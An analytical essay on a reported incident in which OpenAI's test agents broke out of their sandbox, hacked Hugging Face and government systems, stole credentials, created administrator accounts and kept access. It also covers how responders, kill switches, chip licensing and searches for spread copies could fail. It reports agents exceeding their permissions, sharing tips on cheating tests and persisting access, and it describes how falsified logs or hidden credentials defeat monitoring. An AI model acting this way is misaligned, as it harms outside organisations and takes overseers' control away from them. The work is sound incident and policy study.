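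Hugging Face responded much faster than OpenAI, but still took more than four times as long as the agents had needed to spread through several groups of machines. It may have been lucky. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, including those of every central coordinator that METR identified. METR does not know why. Activity at Hugging Face then fell sharply, more than a day before the company shut the agents out. If the coordinators had kept running, the company might have taken longer to shut them out, or lost more.

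The investigation was also delayed unexpectedly. The first commercial AI models that Hugging Face tried refused to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events because the records contained real attack commands. Tom's Hardware identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, and did in hours what it says would usually take days. Responders who need AI to keep up with AI agents should therefore check beforehand that their chosen model will do the work.

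OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, unaware of its own part in the attack. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted. The alert that led to a stop, on 19 July, concerned a different attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research network.

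| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since alert |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert | – |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to reach and read 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine outside their sandbox | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |
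| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the administrator account | 12 h 52 min |

The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI reports no attempt to disable the tool, but agents trying to avoid detection would have had a reason to make one.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because an intruder had used them. The companies then realised they were investigating the same incident. Tom's Hardware counts ten days from the hack until OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were responsible. By OpenAI's dates, it was nine days, and the public announcement came the day after OpenAI told Hugging Face.

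About 205 hours passed between the first extraction of secrets from Hugging Face and the start of the stop. Noticing took 97% of that time, and verifying and deciding took the other five and a half hours. However, people had already looked at the agents' activity on 27 June and allowed it to continue, so most of the 22 days after that day's alert are better counted as time to decide. This suggests that OpenAI needed more than better detection.

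Removing the model took longer than stopping the test. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic on computers that OpenAI controlled.

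### An alert more than a day earlier

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and some noted that it was probably unauthorised. A day would have been enough if people had acted as quickly as they did on 19 July, when they began to stop the tests within six hours of the alert.

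The monitor might do worse on a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has studied yet, because OpenAI improved its ability to catch this kind while investigating the incident. The page would also help only if people treated it as a reason to stop. The security alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, far earlier than the page would have come, but the tests continued. OpenAI has since told its responders to pause an activity if they cannot quickly rule out a severe alert, which addresses that failure more directly than extra monitoring does.

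### What the response cost

Neither company has published a total cost. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The main items were:

- **Immediate stops.** OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each workload before letting it resume.
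- **Paused training.** It halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.
- **Continuing overhead.** The expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks, although the figure varies widely.
- **A delayed model.** OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, its next major model, and many research projects that used Astra were still paused in mid-August.

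The escape does not account for all of this delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) gives a separate reason: OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety policy, and Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), which described the pause as the first time the company had halted parts of its development over safety. The delay was also fairly short, as OpenAI announced it on 7 August and was releasing Astra by 7 September.

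Hugging Face rebuilt the machines that the agents had compromised, replaced the affected credentials and many others as a precaution, and hired outside investigators. Its staff worked around the clock. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He was asking for investment, so the figure does not measure the company's losses. METR estimates that the outside inquiry used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied, in six days.

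These losses were bearable partly because only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the main model, and they used it for research. The second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, was a commercial product and remained available to customers. OpenAI argues that the commercial version has protections that the tested version lacked. Its experiments support this, showing that the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to break into outside systems during the test more than a hundredfold. Still, OpenAI never had to decide whether to withdraw a model that its customers relied on, which would have been much more expensive.

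### Did the agents try to persist?

The encouraging interpretation is that a first serious escape ended without lasting harm and the two companies could afford the response. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers or products. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The agents still ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by stopping the tests.

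The less encouraging interpretation is that people succeeded only because the agents were not trying to survive or hide from them. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They used a server that OpenAI owned to plan the attack, and in early July they used it so heavily that it crashed. A system trying to stay undetected would have avoided that. OpenAI also reports no attempt to copy a model to outside computers.

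The agents did try to persist in the narrower sense of keeping their access. They created accounts that would outlast their runs and set up a way to keep sending commands to Hugging Face's servers. The agent that started the main message board passed its research to a second agent with the same task and a larger budget, and the second agent went on to direct hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found an administrator key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the server. The agents didn't need to want to survive for this to happen, because later agents could use what earlier ones left behind.

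The measured delays would have been dangerous against a system that was trying to spread. The agents returned to the internet on 8 July, and nearly 12 days passed before the effort to stop them began on 19 July. In the earlier invented example, ten rogue copies that doubled every day would have become about 20,000 after 11 days, while responders could remove only fifty a day. Real copying might be slower, and moving a large model's files could itself raise an alarm. But no alarm at OpenAI led anyone to stop the agents during those days, and OpenAI had no reason to think that a quieter group would have set one off sooner.

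The encouraging interpretation is therefore right about cost, since the incident shows that companies can afford a pause of several weeks when the system involved has few users. Its case on speed is weaker, because the incident gives little reason to believe that OpenAI would have stopped the agents in July if they had been trying to get away.

### How much outsiders could check

METR and Redwood's investigation is the main outside check on OpenAI's account, but OpenAI limited it to seven questions about what the agents did and why, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The investigators could not examine the earlier activity in training or the later break-in at OpenAI, or assess the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. Hugging Face's records and the agents' transcripts both support the date the intrusion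 at Hugging Face ended. But OpenAI is the only public source for the late-May sighting, the decision on 27 June and the events of 19 July.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators also couldn't run experiments on the main model, which OpenAI had locked away.

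Critics of these terms said that the investigation was too small and too narrow, and that it was not independent, because OpenAI could remove non-public information and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Some wanted an investigator with powers like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR took no payment apart from the computing credits, and wrote that it had noted in the report every redaction by OpenAI that was important to its conclusions. OpenAI also invited the team back twice when its first data proved incomplete. But METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from allowing such investigations had influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions.

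Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. More details may emerge through the courts or state governments. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

### Breaches that came to light later

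OpenAI's search through its older records turned up a breach that nobody had noticed at all. On 18 June, one of its agents had entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) pieces together what happened next from news reports and OpenAI's statements:

- In mid-August, about eight weeks later, OpenAI found the activity.
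- On 10 September, after nearly four more weeks, it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible.
- Staff read the email the next day, and on 15 September the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity for the government.
- On 22 September, Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details.

The government therefore had no warning for 84 days, and then took another 12 to contact the company. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The delay kept the system's owner from checking for damage, although waiting for certainty is a natural way to avoid a false alarm.

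The damage appears to have been small. The agent reached files that were not public (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*), but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen individual patients' records (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*). Accounts differ on whether it reached other systems. Bot Mutiny says the agent reached four government systems, including Medicare, while Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, described the other three as only potentially compromised.

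OpenAI's agents also took over an outside wiki and used it to exchange tips on cheating in tests, Fortune (2026) reported in September. After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Meta reported its own case within weeks. Anthropic nevertheless maintained that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

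OpenAI found the Medicare case only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to search its records, and Anthropic made its own discovery after OpenAI's announcement. Hugging Face's security staff noticed the intruder, and the company told the public within days. If the agents had attacked a target with weaker monitoring, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what its models were doing.

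## Who can order a shutdown and what the order has to reach

OpenAI ended the July incident by stopping its own tests on its own computers. It needed nobody's permission and knew which machines to reach. A shutdown is harder when the developer doesn't control the computers, or controls them and refuses to act. Someone else then needs the legal power to order a stop and a practical way to carry it out.

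*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from the Climate Solutions Lab, an energy policy group at Brown University, examines whether US authorities could stop a rogue system by cutting its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. The analysis covers a system that runs on identifiable hardware and cannot quickly move elsewhere, so it leaves out copies that have already spread to unknown computers.

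### Six rungs, from monitoring to the power grid

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company that deploys the model | The system hides what it does, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from the network voluntarily and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent holds passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
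| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Companies that carry internet traffic, exchanges where networks meet, and data centre landlords | Many private companies must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
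| 6. Cut the grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

AI companies control the first three rungs and have been working on them. OpenAI's new rule on pausing gives responders 30 minutes to identify an alert as a false alarm, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. On 19 July, responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems, which would remove the human decision.

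A rule like this helps only if a monitor raises an alert. Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. Axios reports that the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Those figures come from Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, so the company's current monitoring may do better.

Some companies also sell tools for the second rung. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. It would presumably work less well on accounts that nobody had recorded. OpenAI's agents had created 22 administrator accounts by the time responders removed them in July.

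The third rung also depends on the developer's willingness to act. If Anyone Builds It points out that data centres earn money, and that companies have kept models online after seeing them plan to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a model). In each case the companies found a reason to dismiss the behaviour, for example that the model was too incompetent to succeed. OpenAI did pause its models in July, but the main one involved had few users.

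Colgan and colleagues describe four situations in which the upper rungs would all fail and people might resort to cutting the power. The developer may be unwilling to act, or it may be unable to. The system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may not agree in time that they have lost control.

If each of these had an independent 10% chance of happening, all four would happen together in only one case in 10,000. Colgan and colleagues argue that they are not independent, because a capable system could cause them by persuading, deceiving or threatening the people in charge. A plan that looks safe because it has many layers may therefore be much weaker against an adversary than against an accident.

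### An agent on rented servers

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with an invented case. A developer licenses a leading model to a mid-sized firm, which fine-tunes it (trains it further) to carry out commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, where customers rent space and power for computing equipment.

Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It demands payments that it describes as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the organisations' defenders can respond. The upper rungs fail as follows:

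- **Monitoring.** The agent gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.
- **Credentials.** The agent creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing account. Nobody has a complete list of what it can reach.
- **Model shutdown.** The developer's licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the fine-tuned agent or the servers.

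The data centre operator could still switch the servers off, possibly within minutes of deciding to. But the customer is paying and has verified billing, and the evidence against that customer comes from strangers. The operator might reasonably fear a lawsuit if the accusation turned out to be wrong. If private firms will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to get a shutdown in such cases is through the courts.

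The example doesn't fit their definition of the problem well. They separate loss of control from deliberate misuse and ordinary system failure because the latter two "have owners who can be ordered to act", but this agent has an owner too. The firm leases the servers, and a judge could order it to stop using them. The need for proof would delay the order, since the firm could produce clean logs and sincerely deny everything. Investigators would have to compare the victims' records with traffic leaving the data centre, as OpenAI and Hugging Face eventually compared credentials in July.

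After the servers were switched off, the victims would also have to find and cancel the agent's credentials in several hundred organisations. Otherwise, any other copy of the agent, or a criminal who obtained the list of credentials, could still use them.

### Why so many sites could run a model

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that the sites able to run a dangerous system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those able to train one.

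A rough calculation shows how large the difference is. A model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it processes text in tokens. Producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. Training takes about six per parameter for each token of training text, because the computer must also work out how to correct the parameters. With *N* parameters and *D* training tokens:

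*training ≈ 6 × N × D operations*

*running ≈ 2 × N operations per token*

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a developer needs roughly 35,000 chips to finish in 100 days. To run the model, an operator mainly needs enough memory to hold it. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on 16 chips with 100 gigabytes each. The training chips could therefore hold more than 2,000 copies.

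The electricity use differs just as much. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the training site draws more than 50 megawatts, which a utility would almost certainly notice. The 16 chips draw 24 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American homes. In a large data centre, a utility couldn't identify that load from the meter or cut it without also cutting the other users' power. Serving millions of customers takes far more chips, but a rogue agent doesn't need to do that.

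This limits how much governments can achieve by watching the largest sites. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute catalogue the tools a government might use to stop AI development or use. They note that once someone has trained a dangerous system, controls on training matter less and authorities need ways to restrict the running of models. A register of huge training centres would be a good start for preventing the next dangerous model, but it would miss many of the places where an existing one could run.

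### Why a power cut would be slow

Colgan and colleagues find five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

**Locating the agent.** Investigators might know which company's account an agent uses without knowing which building it runs in. A cloud provider can usually tell them, if it cooperates and its records are accurate. An agent that rents servers through several intermediaries would take longer to trace. Investigators also couldn't find the agent by looking for large buildings or high power use, because it would run on a small number of chips.

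**Backup power.** Operators design data centres to keep running through a power failure, typically on batteries until generators start. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on power generated or stored on site. If a utility cut the line, a data centre might therefore keep running until its fuel ran out, unless someone entered the building and stopped the generators. That person would need the operator's cooperation or a legal right of entry, so a grid cut may not be enough to overcome an operator's refusal to shut down.

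US electricity law does not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial customer in an emergency such as a loss of control over AI. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that lawmakers did not write the rules for a world in which something happening by itself in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but by then an agent could have copied itself to another site. Several bodies, including the utility, the grid operator, and state and federal officials, might also have to agree on who should act.

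Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles in a civilisational emergency. For example, officials might not wait for a judge while hospitals were failing across the country. The paper bases its argument on a moderately dangerous system, like the agent on rented servers. In such a case, a utility manager would probably ask a lawyer before cutting off a customer's power.

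The moderate case is also where a quick stop would be most valuable, because officials who can move fast only once the danger is overwhelming may use up the response window waiting. Backup power would be a problem in either case, because generators keep running regardless of what officials have the legal authority to do.

Colgan and colleagues argue that current policy proposals would not close these gaps, because the proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. They offer no plan for fixing this, but some remedies follow from their diagnosis. Legislators could name one official who may order a disconnection, and could require data centres to have a manual way to cut both grid and backup power. Operators could keep a current record of which customer uses which rack, so that responders could switch off a few machines and leave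 the rest running.

### Choosing a response before knowing who is attacking

Officials may not agree that an AI system is the cause of a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that explored this problem. Participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who prepare security decisions for the president. They faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The organisers asked them to work out what it meant for national security, discuss possible actions and recommend what the president should do.

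Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else. If China launched the attack, the president might threaten retaliation. If the agents had escaped from everyone's control, he might need China's help to shut down servers there, and a threat could destroy the chance of getting it. Participants therefore wanted a way to attribute the attack quickly before they chose a response.

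This makes verification take longer, because responders must establish that an attack is real and then work out who or what is behind it. After Hugging Face shut the agents out in July, it took the company and OpenAI another week to learn whose they were, even though both wanted to cooperate and nobody suspected a foreign government.

Some actions don't have to wait for attribution. A hospital can disconnect an infected network whoever is attacking it, and a cloud provider can suspend an account that is plainly being used to break into other companies. Waiting for attribution mainly delays actions aimed at a particular opponent, such as military retaliation or a request for help from another government. A response plan could list the measures that make sense whatever the explanation, so officials could take those first.

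Many participants also thought that present capabilities would be inadequate and that an effective response to rogue agents might be nearly impossible. They were reacting to a scenario in which the agents had already spread widely through computer systems, so their pessimism is weak evidence about how hard it would be to stop an agent caught earlier on known servers. They prioritized faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan drawn up before the crisis, all of which would help in both cases.

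### What Britain refused and what it is building

In the autumn of 2026, British politicians debated whether ministers should have a last-resort power to shut down AI. Computer Weekly describes an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, that would let a minister turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Eleven MPs and Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, supported it. Members of the House of Lords also called for emergency powers, according to Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

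The UK government rejected the call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). Parliament had not yet voted, although the headline of Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) attributes the rejection to Parliament.

The case for the refusal is that a British switch would not reach most of the systems that matter. Monitor reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, understood the government's decision. He thinks an off switch in one country would be unworkable and largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers and the whole infrastructure behind them. Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, makes the same point more bluntly in its headline, which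 quotes a remark about superintelligences "created in the US". Kelly's article adds a concern about reliance on foreign technology, which a switch would not address because British firms would still depend on systems that people elsewhere control.

These are good reasons not to rely on a national switch, but weaker reasons not to have one. The agent on rented servers might be running in a data centre near London, and a minister with no power to order a shutdown would then face the same delays as officials in the United States. A switch that could be used in only one case in ten would still help, as long as nobody neglected other defences because of it.

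The government has since chosen to build expertise and gather information. On 12 October, the minister for AI told Parliament that Britain would set up a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, also said the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks. A week later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government proposed its own amendment to the same bill, meant to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry will settle the details.

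Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a government clause, tabled the month the article appeared, as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Such a power could help ministers notice and verify a loss of control sooner, but it might be hard to enforce against an unwilling company with no staff or property in Britain.

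On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). The government supports human control as an international principle but has declined a domestic power to enforce it in an emergency. These positions are consistent if ministers think only international action would work, but until nations reach such an agreement, Britain depends on the companies that run the systems.

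### What the United States can and cannot order

The main US arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump; "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Better controls and outside checks could make the upper rungs of the ladder more reliable, but they would not help officials stop a system if its developer refused or if it ran on the servers of a firm that had not signed the accord.

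Bills in Congress would go further. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and others introduced, would require companies to be able to shut down their own rogue models. According to DW, a company would do this by disabling or slowing down technical processes, not by using a physical switch. The requirement would strengthen the third rung. In Colgan and colleagues' example, however, the developer has no operational control over the fine-tuned agent, so a duty to shut down its own models would help only if the developer also had to keep that control when it licensed a model to others.

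Under a related proposal, a federal department would have to be notified of incidents within seven days and would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A seven-day deadline would have given Australia much earlier notice of the breach of its Medicare portal, which it waited 84 days to hear about. But these deadlines are too long to help contain an incident in progress, since OpenAI's agents spread through several groups of Hugging Face's machines in less than 13 hours.

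The US government has shown that it can get a major model switched off quickly when the developer obeys. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled them for every customer to ensure compliance. Although the models had not escaped anyone's control, the order shows that officials can avoid the difficulties of electricity law by writing to a company that runs its own service and intends to obey.

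### Chips that need permission to run

Hardware could make it possible to stop a system without the cooperation of its developer or landlord. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation, which it called an operating licence. If the issuing authority withheld the licence, the chip would stop. Backup generators could not keep it running, and officials would not have to enter the building.

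Shorter licences would stop chips sooner in an emergency, but they would also make a false alarm or technical fault more disruptive. Suppose each chip needs a new licence every seven days, with renewals spread evenly over the week. If the authority stopped issuing licences, half the chips would still be running three and a half days later, and the last would stop after seven days. Hourly licences would stop every chip within an hour, but a failure of the licensing system that lasted more than an hour would then shut down every healthy data centre as well.

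The authority would also have to know which chips to stop. If it could identify only the region or the cloud company, it would have to withhold licences from many innocent users. If it knew nothing, it would have to decide whether to cut off chips nationwide. Licensing therefore works best with records of where chips are and who uses them.

Sources differ on how close the technology is. Axios reports that versions of it already exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Barnett and colleagues rated hardware controls of this kind as low in readiness in 2025, a category for tools without working prototypes. Both can be right if simple locks exist but none could withstand a determined attacker, such as an AI system good at finding security flaws.

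Barnett and colleagues rated some simpler measures as ready to use, including inspecting data centres periodically, tracking chip shipments through manufacturers, and applying restrictions at data centres. A government that wanted to shorten its response time within the next year or two would do better to start with these.

Licensed chips would also take years to replace those already in use, and countries with access to advanced chips would need to agree to put the mechanism in all new ones. In the invented calculation above, one copy of a large model ran on 16 chips. A few old or unlicensed machines could therefore keep a rogue copy running, though they could not support the millions of copies or the new training runs that a larger threat might involve.

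### The danger of the power itself

A system for shutting down AI quickly is also a target for attackers. Someone who took over a national licensing system could disable hospitals, banks and defences that relied on AI without having to break into any of them. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the AI Kill Switch Act, arguing that a built-in switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. That claim is too general, because a switch that works only by hand inside one building would be of little use to a distant attacker. The argument is stronger against a remote switch that reaches many sites at once, since the speed and reach that make it useful in an emergency would also make it valuable to an attacker.

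Governments could misuse a shutdown power even if no attacker were involved. The June order to Anthropic suggests how. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted that the government had not made the order public. Anthropic said it had received no specific details of the security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The order even covered the company's own foreign employees. The government may have had a sound reason, but customers who lost access could not judge it. A government with a general shutdown power could use orders like this to punish a company it disliked, favour that company's competitors or silence a service that its critics used.

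Barnett and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI, acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand government authority. They argue that controls imposed after dangerous systems are in use would have to be far more intrusive and might not work at all. This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but a government could misuse early controls too.

Safeguards could reduce the danger without making the power useless. A law might let an official order an immediate stop at a named site for 72 hours, and require a judge to approve any extension. The government would have to publish its reasons afterwards and compensate the owner if the alarm proved false. Because a judge would review the order only after it took effect, the review would not delay the shutdown, whereas requiring approval first could use up all the time available to respond. Later review would do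 less to restrain a government that controlled its courts, or to limit the harm from a shutdown so broad that 72 hours was long enough to cause serious damage.

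## Whether copies that have spread can be removed

Responders can only shut down machines they know about. If a model has copied itself to other computers, they have to find those copies too, and a single copy they miss could start the spread again. Their chance of removing every copy depends on how many exist when the search begins and how likely they are to find each one.

### How delay makes the search harder

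The simplest model of the spread assumes that every copy produces new ones at the same constant rate. If there are *N₀* copies at the start, the number after a delay *T* is:

*N = N₀ × e^(gT)*

If the number of copies grows at rate *g*, it doubles in a time of about 0.69/*g*. If responders find each copy with probability *p*, independently of the others, their chance of finding all *N* copies is *p^N*.

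Suppose there is one copy at first, the number of copies doubles daily, and responders start searching after 11 days. That is slightly less time than OpenAI's agents spent back on the internet in July before anyone began to stop them. By then there are 2,048 copies. If responders have a 99% chance of finding each one, their chance of finding them all is about one in a billion, and on average they miss about 20. If there were only ten copies, the same search would find them all about 90% of the time.

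The doubling time matters enormously. The table shows the same 11-day delay and the same 99% search at other speeds.

| Doubling time | Copies after 11 days | Chance of finding every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | About 4.2 million | Practically zero |
| 1 day | 2,048 | About one in a billion |
| 2 days | About 45 | 63% |
| 3 days | About 13 | 88% |
| 7 days | About 3 | 97% |

If copies double daily, cutting the share that responders miss to a tenth makes up for less than three and a half days of delay. Responders with a 99% chance of finding each copy can deal with about ten copies and still have a 90% chance of finding them all. At 99.9%, they can deal with about 105, but a population of ten would grow to that size in that time.

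### Limits on growth and on searching

Copies cannot keep doubling once they run out of suitable machines. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, a study of how quickly defenders would have to react to self-spreading programs, used a standard model of infectious disease that includes this limit:

*di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)*

Here *i* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and *β* measures how quickly an infected machine reaches others. Growth is almost exponential while *i* is small, and it slows toward zero as *i* approaches 1. If only 1,000 machines in the world could run the model in the illustration, responders would face about 670 copies after 11 days instead of 2,048, but their chance of finding every copy would still be about one in 860. A shortage of machines therefore helps most if it is severe, or if it means that copies take longer to find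 each new machine from the start.

Money is another limit. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the nonprofit Palisade Research, puts the price of renting a chip that can run a small but capable model at $1 to $2 an hour. At that price, 2,048 copies would cost roughly $50,000 to $100,000 a day. Copies on rented machines would need a large income, and their payments would leave records. Copies on hijacked machines would pay nothing, but the owners might notice someone else using their hardware.

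The assumption that searches are independent is also wrong, and it can make removal look either harder or easier than it is. Suppose every copy leaves the same trace, and there is a 99% chance that responders recognise it. They will find either all of the copies or none, so their chance of complete success is 99% no matter how many copies there are. But if they fail, repeating the same search will not help.

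Repeating a search works very well if the searches are independent and the copies have stopped spreading. A second 99% search would reduce the 20 or so missed copies to an average of 0.2, and a third would almost certainly find anything left. The one-in-a-billion figure applies only to a single search. But in a real case, most copies would probably be fairly easy to find, while a few would be in places where nobody had thought to look.

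Anthropic had this problem in 2026 when it searched its records for incidents in which its models had attacked real systems. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. But the AI agents it used to gather the transcripts had missed a whole set, which contained a fourth incident, so rescanning the original 141,000 could not have found it. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while assembling records to share with METR, and then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

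### One worm that lingered and one that patching could stop

Computer worms are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help, and past outbreaks provide measurements of how fast copies spread and how fast people respond. On 19 July 2001, the Code Red worm began to spread through a known flaw in Microsoft's web server software. According to Moore and colleagues, it infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours and at its peak reached 2,000 new ones a minute. Network operators blocked its traffic by hand, which protected parts of the internet but did not halt the worm. It took 16 days for most owners of vulnerable machines to fix the flaw, and thousands still had not done so six weeks later. One estimate of the recovery cost, including later strains, was more than $2.6 billion.

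Moore and colleagues then simulated how fast an automatic quarantine would have had to act to keep a worm like Code Red to 1% of vulnerable machines in the first day. They compared two methods:

- **Blocking machines.** Defenders list each infected machine and refuse its traffic. They have to react within 20 minutes of each infection, because after that an infected machine will typically have infected another.
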